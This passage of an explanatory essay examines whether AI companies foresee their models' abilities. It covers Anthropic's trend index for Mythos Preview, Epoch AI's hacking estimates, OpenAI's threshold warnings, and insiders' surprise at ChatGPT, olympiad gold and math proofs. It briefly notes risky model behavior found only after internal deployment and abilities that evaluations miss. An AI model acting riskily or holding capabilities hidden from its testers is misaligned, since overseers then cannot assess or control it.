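Anthropic published another kind of evidence with Mythos Preview, a measure of how far the model departed from the company's own trend. The difficulty in measuring this is that models several years apart have rarely taken the same tests. Early models fail the hard ones, and nobody bothers to give late models the easy ones. Exam designers have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different papers, and solve it with a method called item response theory. In a common version, a model with ability A is expected to get this score on a test of difficulty D:

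score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

The constant s describes how steeply scores on a test rise with ability. If s is 1, a model whose ability A equals the test's difficulty D should score 50 percent, and one whose ability is 2 units higher should score 88 percent. A computer looks for the values of A, D and s that best match all the known scores at once. Two models that share no tests can still be compared if a chain of other models and tests connects them.

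Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that uses this approach. Anthropic's version adds its private test results. It covers about 300 models, mostly other companies' models from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. The two sets of data overlap only slightly, so Anthropic's numbers can't be compared directly with the public index.

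To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted its own models by date and kept only those that set a new high. It split this series at a chosen model, fitted a straight line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean the rate of improvement had not changed. Anthropic tried the split at each of the three models before the latest and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

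The ratio varies so much partly because one large jump raises the average rate more over a short period than over a long one. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and each gains 3 points until the newest gains 6. If the later period begins at the previous model, the gain is 6 points in three months, twice the earlier rate. If it begins two models before that, the gain is 12 points in nine months, only 1.33 times the earlier rate.

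Uncertainty about the newest model's position makes the ratio even less reliable. Most of the tests are too easy for Mythos Preview, and easy tests barely distinguish between strong models. Under the formula above, a model 4 units beyond a test's difficulty should score 98.2 percent and one 5 units beyond should score 99.3 percent. A few badly written questions could hide that difference. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the tests. It called the error bars for Mythos Preview "quite large" and warned that a different reasonable choice of tests could raise or lower the model's index score.

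To check whether the jump was an illusion of hindsight, Anthropic refitted the whole index for each past release date, using only the data available at that time. If every new model had looked like a break in the trend at release and then fallen back into line as harder tests arrived, Mythos Preview would not be unusual. The check is sensible, but the company describes it without publishing the result for each date. It cautiously concluded that the model appeared to be above the earlier trend, but that the size of the bend varied significantly depending on the data or method. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who analyzes AI developments, thought the picture was fairly clear. In *Claude Mythos #3*, he described "a remarkably clear trendline over time, until Mythos breaks high".

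### Was Anthropic surprised?

The jump above Anthropic's own trend does not establish that insiders were also surprised, because the company introduced this way of tracking progress together with Mythos Preview. The jump was therefore calculated after the fact, rather than measured against an earlier forecast. Someone at the company who had extended the trend line in January would have guessed too low, but it is unknown whether anyone there did so or believed the result.

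There is also reason to think that some employees expected a better model than the trend line suggested. Anthropic attributes the jump to specific research advances but keeps the details secret. It says people made these advances, and that it interviewed those involved to confirm that AI models had not given them significant help. These people knew about the advances before the model was finished, and may have tested them on small models first, as the previous section described. That would have given them grounds to expect more than an outsider who only extended the line.

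The public record suggests that Anthropic learned during training that the model was unusually strong, learned how good it was at hacking soon after it could be used, and learned about some of its riskiest behavior only after deploying it internally. This supports the claim that developers find out early more than the stronger claim that they know before training. The weaker claim also fits the company's actions, since a firm that had expected this model all along would have had more time to prepare harder tests and a longer review.

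Anthropic had previously argued that a new model was probably safe in part because similar, slightly weaker models had been. It gave this argument less weight in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, because the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases.

Insiders can also overestimate a model at first. In the first weeks of internal use, employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Early excitement inside a company is therefore a poor substitute for measurement, and Graham's remark about the first few hours is credible mainly because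 later tests supported it.

### How large the jump looked from outside

Epoch AI made its own estimate two months after the announcement, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. An outsider relying on the trend would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026 rather than April.

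This estimate is independent of Anthropic's internal index, but Epoch AI took its scores from public sources that included Anthropic's results from running its own models. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic gave its ExploitBench results and full transcripts to the test's creators, who verified them. The jump is specific to one part of hacking, writing exploits. The interval's lower end is well above zero, which is good evidence that the advance is real.

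The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organizations and found that they exceeded the 2025 average by 142 percent in April 2026 and by 262 percent in May. The increase coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in credits for searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that developers had already scanned with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model went any deeper than the earlier tools. So part of the ability that alarmed people in April may have already existed but gone unused, in which case both insiders and outsiders had failed to measure it.

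According to Epoch AI's analysis, some outside groups had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while others had tested the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. The early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, which is why some people concluded that the excitement was exaggerated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later reported that the April version completed a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Every other model had failed all ten. The improvement between the two versions was large enough that a tester with early access, or an employee who saw only an early checkpoint, could honestly report the model's abilities and still be wrong about the finished product.

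### Did the steeper trend continue?

When Anthropic published the ratio of 1.86 to 4.3, it said it didn't know whether the faster rate would last. One model above a trend could mean that progress has become permanently faster, in which case each later model would be further above the old line. It could also mean that a single advance raised the line, and that later models will improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. Developers would need results from later models to know which had happened.

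The next release gave little information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in late May, reported that this model did not advance the frontier. In June came Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. By September the company had enough new models to draw a conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives these readings on a scale that sets an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, at 130:

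| Model | Release | Index | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

The index rose by about 2.5 points in a little under three months. All three models were above the old trend line by a similar margin, as expected if the line had moved up without changing slope. Anthropic concluded that the Mythos Preview jump was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". On this evidence, the April ratio described that jump well but was a poor predictor of later progress.

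The conclusion is plausible but not certain. The gaps between these models are around 1.3 points, while each interval is 9 to 11 points wide, so a modest acceleration could easily go unnoticed. A jump in one ability may also not show up in an overall index. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release and found it much better than other recent Claude models at a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It considered this consistent with above-trend improvement in some skills that matter for AI research, though the model remained below expert level on tasks that needed more judgment. METR also noted that Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks.

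Nothing since then points clearly to a second leap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, judged the version released in November moderately more capable than the one before. He also cited METR's estimate that AI was by then speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. If that is right, the trend could steepen again. Researchers' advances explained the jump in April, but a lasting acceleration would come from models helping to build their successors. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its indicators of such a speed-up lag behind events, so a company may be slow to recognize a change in its own rate of progress even when it has every test result.

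### OpenAI's warnings before the fact

OpenAI publicly warned that a threshold was close before any of its models had reached it, which Anthropic did not do with its index. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, defines a "High" level for several dangerous abilities. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In cybersecurity, it is High if it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

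OpenAI gave its first biology warning on 25 February 2025, in the system card for its deep research tool. It wrote that its models were on the cusp of the High level and that it expected them to reach it soon. It repeated the warning more prominently on 18 June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. On 17 July, it launched ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. The launch came 142 days after the February warning and 29 days after the June one.

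On 10 December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity. It released the first model it treated as High, GPT-5.3-Codex, 57 days later, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI had given a briefer warning in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, about eleven weeks before it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

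OpenAI published these dated statements before the event, so they are stronger evidence of foresight than anything in the Mythos Preview record. But it gave neither a probability nor a date for reaching the High threshold, so reaching it at almost any time within a year would have counted as a success. OpenAI also decides for itself when to treat a model as High. In both cases it did so as a precaution, saying it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Its own decision could therefore make the forecast appear correct even if the model had not reached the threshold.

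A model that launches 29 days after a warning has probably finished most of its training when the warning is issued, so OpenAI may have been describing a checkpoint it had already tested. The February warning is harder to explain this way and looks more like a real forecast from the trend in OpenAI's biology scores.

Outsiders could have made part of the cybersecurity forecast themselves. In its December post, OpenAI cited its models' success rate on hacking challenges, which had risen from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Anyone who compared the published scores could see that the High level might be near. But they couldn't see how the next model was doing in training or when OpenAI planned to release it.

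A threshold warning also doesn't indicate how far past the threshold a model will go. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. People who had taken OpenAI's warning seriously had good reason to expect dangerous hacking abilities by the spring of 2026, but they could not have predicted from it that a model would be seven months ahead of the trend.

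## Insiders' own accounts of what surprised them

Companies rarely publish what their employees expected of a model before it existed. Outsiders mostly learn of those expectations from interviews, social media posts and press leaks, usually after the model has become famous. The most familiar stories are about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI's employees had access to ChatGPT before the public did, and it didn't impress them. "None of us were that enamored by it," the company's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI's leaders decided to shelve the chatbot and focus on more specialized products. They changed their minds in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company.

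The day before ChatGPT launched, Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff not to expect "more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023), citing the New York Times. Some employees started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

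These were predictions about ChatGPT's popularity. Nobody needed to bet on whether it could write a poem or explain a joke, because they could try it. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said he had expected ChatGPT to be intuitive and to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the mainstream. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher there, said that people who work on the models all the time forget how surprising they can be to everyone else. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said, "Like, honestly, we don't understand." The fuller quotation in Futurism makes it clear that he was talking about why ChatGPT had gone viral, though the short version could be read as a comment on the model itself.

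Brockman also said that nobody at OpenAI had thought the chatbot was "really useful". Abilities and reception are harder to separate in this remark, because how useful a model is depends partly on what it can do. Employees knew how the model behaved in conversation, but they had probably not tested many of the uses that made it popular. Those who tried it on their own work may not have noticed what it could do for a student or a shopkeeper.

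OpenAI's leaders decided to shelve ChatGPT before they knew how the public would react, so that decision is better evidence of low expectations than the interviews are. Later, by contrast, OpenAI staff saw a weaker response to better models than they were used to. Employees told Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati that usage used to surge with every big upgrade to the underlying model, but that more recent gains in its intelligence didn't seem to matter to most users. Knowing that a model is better is evidently not enough to predict how people will respond to it.

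### Gold at the 2025 mathematics olympiad

Insiders' accounts of OpenAI's result on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad concern a model's ability to write mathematical proofs. In this yearly contest, high-school students write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's problems under the same time limits, without tools or internet access. It earned 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

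Noam Brown, one of the researchers responsible for OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad, wrote that people at a leading AI company "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else". But he said this result "was a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

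The project's history explains how that could happen. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, recorded soon after the contest, the team said its ideas had come together about six months earlier and the final push took only two months. The core team was Brown, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, although they relied on other groups' work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing infrastructure. Brown gave Wei most of the credit. Many colleagues were skeptical when Wei first proposed his technique, but OpenAI let him pursue it.

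The technique addressed a limit of earlier reinforcement learning. If a mathematics problem has a single number as its answer, a program can check the answer and reward the model automatically, but a proof may run to several pages and take an expert hours to grade. Wei's team found a way to train a model on tasks this hard to check and has kept the details secret. The team also let the model work on a problem for hours rather than minutes, using several processes in parallel.

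Hsu told Scientific American (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025) that the extra thinking time brought "surprising gains". The team had run the model on an internal set of test problems, and when Wei graded the results, Hsu began to think that gold might be within reach.

A colleague elsewhere at OpenAI would have had trouble predicting this. Trends from the company's earlier models reflected its earlier training methods, and Khatri and colleagues' experiments show that changing the method can change the performance ceiling a model approaches. The few people who knew about the new method had to wait hours for each test and then grade proofs by hand. Many employees therefore learned of the ability at almost the same time as the public.

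### "No chance" at two to one

The podcast also gives some of the few available numbers on what insiders expected. In Wei's first week at OpenAI, Brown asked him when a model would win olympiad gold, and Wei thought it "really unlikely" in 2025. About two months before the contest, Brown was willing to bet on gold. As Brown tells it, another OpenAI researcher said there was really no chance and that he would happily bet against the team at two-to-one odds, but later decided that betting against colleagues would be bad for morale.

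At those odds, the researcher put the chance of gold at less than one in three. Events with a probability of 30 percent happen often, so someone who had written down that number in May would have had little reason to be astonished in July. If Brown hadn't mentioned the odds, readers would have learned only that an OpenAI researcher had dismissed the idea two months before it happened.

Expectations also varied within the team. Wei said they felt they had a strong chance but knew it wasn't certain. Hsu remembered the mood as not especially optimistic, because the model still had to improve quite a bit a month or two before the contest.

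### How big a jump was it?

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), Brown describes the gold-level score as "a milestone that many considered years away". Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was weak evidence of new capabilities. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American olympiad team. An olympiad usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had only one, which Chen rated 50. The five problems that OpenAI's model solved had ratings from 5 to 25, and other AI systems had already solved harder ones:

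| System | Contest | Rating of hardest problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, a Google system specialized in formal proofs | 2024 olympiad | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think | 2025 American olympiad | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best of four tries | 2025 olympiad | 25 |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 olympiad | 25 |

Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability. OpenAI's model had one chance to submit each proof, and its five proofs had no logical gaps. A Google model solved the same five problems, so the result wasn't a fluke of OpenAI's method.

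The table doesn't show how badly the publicly available models did overall. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 out of 42 points in an outside evaluation, when a bronze medal required 19. None of them solved the first problem, which was the easiest for people. But the evaluators thought Gemini's incomplete proofs on two problems were not far from full credit. If a model has the right idea but makes a logical error in most of its proofs, a modest reduction in these errors can raise its score a great deal. The earlier 20-step example is similar, because the success rate jumps as errors at each step become steadily rarer.

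Gold also depended on which problems the organizers chose. If the contest had included a second problem the model couldn't solve, it would probably have solved four and earned 28 points. Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems in 2024 and won silver. Brown's skeptical colleague would then have looked right, even with the same model.

This makes the employees' surprise less informative about how suddenly the model's abilities grew, but it doesn't make the surprise insincere. People at OpenAI had been predicting whether a model would win gold without knowing how hard the problems would be. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, said the team had done "very little IMO-specific work", so the methods might also improve the company's models at other tasks, which may be another reason the employees were impressed.

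### Disappointment at OpenAI and a surprise from DeepSeek

Insiders can expect too much of a model as well as too little. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI employees who had tested Orion, the planned successor to GPT-4, found that it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported the same month that the model had not reached the performance OpenAI wanted. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

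The reports fit the scaling experiments, which suggest that a company can accurately forecast a larger model's loss and still overestimate how much better the model will be at programming. But the sources were anonymous and OpenAI has never published the scores it hoped for, so readers can't tell whether the employees had a numerical forecast or simply hoped for another leap like the previous one. The leak embarrassed OpenAI, so it is unlikely to have been advertising, although an employee who preferred a different research project might have had reasons to stress the shortfall.

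Disappointments like this probably happen more often than the public record suggests. A company will announce a model that exceeds expectations and let its researchers give interviews about it. It can cancel a weak model, delay it or release it under a more modest name without explaining what anyone had predicted. Insiders' public accounts will therefore overrepresent cases in which staff underestimated a model.

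Shlegeris gives DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, as an example of a model that surprised employees of rival American companies. He also reports that some AI companies track rumors about their competitors well, and that he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. These rumors apparently gave little warning about DeepSeek. An American engineer could have used private scaling data to estimate what a given amount of computing power could achieve, but not how well a team in China was using it.

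Shlegeris summarizes his impression of many people's reactions, without naming anyone or giving a forecast. But together with the press reports, his account suggests that insiders erred in both directions within a few weeks in late 2024, with some overestimating their own company's model and others underestimating a competitor's.

### What mathematicians at the companies expected in 2026

During the podcast about the olympiad, the host asked whether AI would be solving Millennium Prize problems a year later. These are seven famous mathematical problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. Wei answered that they were "still very far away". In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Wei was right that it would take more than a year, but only by about two months.

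He reasoned from how long problems take people to solve. Two years earlier, companies had tested models on grade-school problems that a good student solves in a couple of seconds. An olympiad problem takes about an hour and a half. A research breakthrough might take 1,500 hours, and whole fields had worked on the Millennium problems for lifetimes.

These figures could have supported a bolder forecast. Going from two seconds to an hour and a half is a 2,700-fold increase in about two years. At that pace, the next thousandfold increase, to 1,500 hours, would take about 21 months and arrive in the spring of 2027. OpenAI announced the first AI solution to a fairly famous open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, sooner than that, in May 2026 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Human working time is a crude measure of difficulty, so this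 calculation was not very reliable. Still, Wei's forecast was more cautious than his own trend implied, even though he had just watched a model beat his earlier expectation.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on hundreds of problems at once. Retraction Watch counted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, while Williams reports 706 significant results. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

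It is unclear how many successes OpenAI's researchers had expected. Results on 372 of 4,000 problems would be a rate of about 9 percent. A researcher who had tried the model on the first few hundred could have estimated that rate fairly well, but not which of the remaining problems it would solve. Employees watching the experiment would also have seen the solutions accumulate, whereas mathematicians elsewhere learned about all of them in one day. The release therefore illustrates how publication can make progress look more sudden to outsiders, but it is weak evidence of whether insiders foresaw the model's ability.

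### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's expectations before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are better documented. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. It states that all the points that matter for the primes lie on a single line. Mathematicians had already proved this for at least 41.6 percent of those points.

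In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the whole problem. Its first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to continue, mostly with encouragement, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven share to 67.2 percent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, calls this progress unexpected and says the company did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

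Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* was similarly restrained, calling the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November, 102 days after Anthropic's post, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Independent mathematicians confirmed the computer-checked proof the next day.

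Anthropic's August statement was a dated public expectation from insiders, but it concerned only the techniques behind the 67.2 percent result, not whether Claude would find others. It may well have been correct, since the proof takes a different approach, derived from the work of the mathematician Stepanov. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note by Alpöge with a timeline that begins with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October and ends with a proof of a more general hypothesis on 16 November. If the OpenAI result was as important as its place in the timeline suggests, nobody at Anthropic could have taken it into account in August. Readers who inferred from the statement that a proof was far away would have been wrong, though Anthropic never said that it was.

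Alpöge was one of two Anthropic mathematicians who had checked the August result, so few people were better placed to judge what Claude could do. He still wrote that its progress had "amazed" him and that Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line". He had chosen the general approach himself, which suggests he thought it might work. But he gave no probability, so it's impossible to say how unlikely he had thought a complete proof was.

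Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, had examined the August paper for Anthropic at short notice. After the November announcement, he told the news agency AFP, "I really did not see this coming at all" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle*, 2026). He had seen one of Claude's best results early, but evidently couldn't tell from it how quickly the next one would come. Forecasters without special access were surprised too, having recently expected a proof around 2035.

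Within Anthropic, too, only a few people may have known. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reports that Alpöge messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the Sunday night before the announcement to ask about making the result public. Amodei may have heard about the work earlier, but by Alpöge's timeline the proof of the more general hypothesis was not complete until the next day. An employee in another department could easily have been as surprised on Friday as anyone outside the company.

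The announcement came one day after Anthropic's stock market debut. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher claims to have proven Riemann hypothesis using Claude* that the company had raised over $93 billion and made no official statement about the proof that day. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and acknowledged that people could view it cynically. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't cast doubt on the proof, because anyone can check it by computer, but there is no such check on what Alpöge had expected or how amazed he was.

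### How far to trust these accounts

People tend to remember their earlier expectations as closer to what happened than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This could have affected Brown's story about the bet. He says he was willing to back the team two months ahead, but nobody took the bet, so there is no public record of it. Wei's admission that he had thought gold unlikely is more credible in one respect, because it makes him look like a worse forecaster. But it also makes the team's achievement look greater, and he was giving an interview about that achievement.

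Commercial interest can likewise favor either story. A company can advertise a model's power by saying it shocked the company's own engineers, or reassure regulators and customers that the technology is under control by saying it saw the ability coming. The same company may want to do both, depending on whether it is selling a model or defending its safety work. Sounding like a confession therefore doesn't make an admission of surprise reliable.

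Anonymity lets employees describe failures that their employer would rather hide, as in the reports about Orion, but it also makes it hard for readers to tell how much a source knew. The story of the ChatGPT betting pool comes from a single unnamed employee, who may not have seen all the guesses. What a source knew matters especially for claims about a model's abilities. An OpenAI employee who was astonished by the olympiad result may never have seen Wei's internal tests. If so, the astonishment is evidence about secrecy within OpenAI rather than about how predictable the result was.

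Even honest recollections would be a biased sample. Suppose a researcher considers 30 possible breakthroughs over several years and gives each a one-in-three chance of happening by a given date. If the researcher's judgment is good, about 10 will happen. Journalists will ask only about those 10, and the researcher can truthfully say that each had seemed unlikely. If 20 had happened, the researcher would clearly have underestimated progress, but the interviews would sound much the same.

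A set of dated internal forecasts could distinguish between these cases. Each forecast would need to specify a task, a score, a probability and a deadline, and record which test results the forecaster had seen. The set would have to include failed predictions and models the company never released. Outsiders could then compare the insiders' record with forecasts other people made on the same dates, and see how much the private information had helped.

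The evidence made public so far falls well short of that. Brockman's remark and the betting pool preceded ChatGPT's launch, but both were about popularity, and the public learned of them through later press accounts. The odds on olympiad gold were a probability for an actual ability, but the person on the other side of the bet recalled them afterward. Anthropic's August post has a verifiable date but no probability. None of this evidence came from a memoir or a court record.

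Companies almost certainly have better evidence in their files. Teams usually have to say what they hope to achieve when they request computing power, and staff discuss test results in dated messages. These documents would have their own biases, since a team competing for resources has a reason to promise too much. But staff wrote them before they knew the outcome, so a court or regulator that obtained them could check the predictions against the scores.

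## Abilities discovered only after others used the model

A company has no test results for an ability that nobody there thought to test. Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who now runs Anthropic, described such a case at a conference in February 2023. The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* reports him saying that OpenAI found unanticipated abilities while training GPT-3, such as speaking Italian and coding in Python. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also build JavaScript websites. Amodei concluded that to find out some of what a model can do, a developer has to "deploy it to a million people."

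OpenAI's staff found the Italian and the Python, so only the websites count as a user's discovery. Building websites was also a fairly small step for a model that could already program. GPT-3 had learned from internet text, which contains plenty of Italian and JavaScript, and in hindsight none of the three skills is mysterious. Amodei was recalling events from more than two years earlier, but he named particular skills and said how the company learned of them, which makes his account more useful than a general statement that GPT-3 was surprising.

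He also worried that he could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks "and not even know that I've made that". When Anthropic did build one, Claude Mythos Preview, the company had a team testing for hacking skills, which says it noticed the difference within hours. Developers are more likely to miss abilities they don't test for.

### A better way to ask

The most important late discovery about GPT-3 was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so if it has to answer a long problem immediately, it must do all the work within that limit. Writing down intermediate results lets it do more computation and use those results in the next step.

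This improvement required no change to GPT-3, and anyone with access could have tried it on the first day, but it took months of public use for people to notice it. Until they did, anyone who tested GPT-3 on hard problems and demanded an immediate answer got a score that was too low. Bowman cites four papers published between 2021 and 2023, along with a survey by the writer Gwern Branwen that includes unpublished reports, so the discovery has no single author or date. After people found the improvement by accident, OpenAI deliberately trained later models to reason at length.

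Users can also find abilities that surprise one company but not another. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that used a version of GPT-3 with extra training for the game. With the right inputs, players could get the model to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3. OpenAI already knew that GPT-3 could discuss many topics, but the players discovered that the extra training had not removed this ability.

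### How a finished model can improve

Because a test gives only a lower bound on ability, a model can appear to improve after release as people get better at elicitation.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts these improvements into five types. People can connect a model to tools such as a web browser, write better prompts, or build software, called scaffolding, that organizes the model's work on a task. They can also have the model produce several solutions and select the best, or generate new data for further training. Selection alone can make a big difference. If a model solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts, 20 independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 88 percent of the time, and someone who can recognize a correct solution can then select it.

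Davidson and colleagues compared these different techniques by estimating how much more computing power a developer would need in training to get the same improvement, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model answers 40 percent of the questions on a test, and 55 percent when it can use a browser. If a model without a browser would need five times as much training compute to reach 55 percent, the browser's gain is 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20. For comparison, Anthropic's 2023 safety policy required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

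These techniques are cheap, and many people can use them. Extra training typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so improving a model that cost $100 million to train might cost under $1 million. But Davidson and colleagues drew on published results instead of running their own experiments, and researchers rarely publish techniques that failed. A technique that helps a lot on one test may also do little on another, so their figures don't mean that every released model has that much undiscovered ability.

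More recent work shows how much the reserve of undiscovered ability depends on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 on six tests. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a ceiling, the score that only 2 percent of finished models exceed. On four of the tests, the ceiling fitted to earlier models also held for later ones, with the share of later models below it within 2 percentage points of the expected 98 percent. On hard mathematics problems, however, the ceiling kept rising.

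For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling in mathematics rose from 3 to 94 percent over the period, and the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 15 to 52 percent. The comparison matches models by size but not by pretraining compute, and newer models may have trained on more or better text, so the figures overstate how much a tester could have gotten out of an older model.

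Zhang and colleagues also compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with the ceiling for finished models at the same pretraining compute. The base models were already close to the ceiling on the knowledge test, but well below it in mathematics and in following instructions. A company that tests a model right after pretraining can therefore get a fair idea of what the model knows but badly underestimate how well it will eventually reason.

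### Ciphers from the archives

In autumn 2026, people with no special access used general-purpose models to solve ciphers that had gone unsolved for centuries. Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model broke the code in six hours, according to *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. Church said he needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking. He checked the result with Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Tomokiyo said that by mid-October, people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list in about a month.

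Church's scan was a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French Army journal. The model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, tasks normally done by different specialists (The News International, *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, 2026). A developer could have measured each skill separately without realizing that together they could solve ciphers like this one.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra on unsolved ciphers. The AFP story mentions no such test, but the company may have run one without publishing it. Outside researchers had tried earlier models on ciphers. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, a case study from before the autumn wave, used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on encrypted postcards, most of which had simple ciphers that replace each letter with a symbol. Anyone who followed this work knew that language models could help with codes, so the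 surprise in autumn was how difficult a cipher a model could break and how little help it needed.

Benjamin Breen's experience suggests why a company might not have known what its model could do. In the week that GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came out, he published *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), which described his use of both models on open historical problems. He expected groups of historians working with such models to make many advances, which he said was not true even a year earlier. He urged AI companies to start these collaborations, so there were probably few of them. Without historians, a company's testers would have had trouble telling which problems were still open or whether an answer was right.

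The wave of solutions probably makes the models' improvement look larger than it was. Church told AFP that AI mostly brings persistence. Traditional methods can break many of these ciphers, but they take weeks, and historians have more important things to do. Some of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list may therefore have stayed unsolved more from neglect than difficulty. Church also said that some tough problems could stay unsolved for years, because AI has less relevant data to work with.

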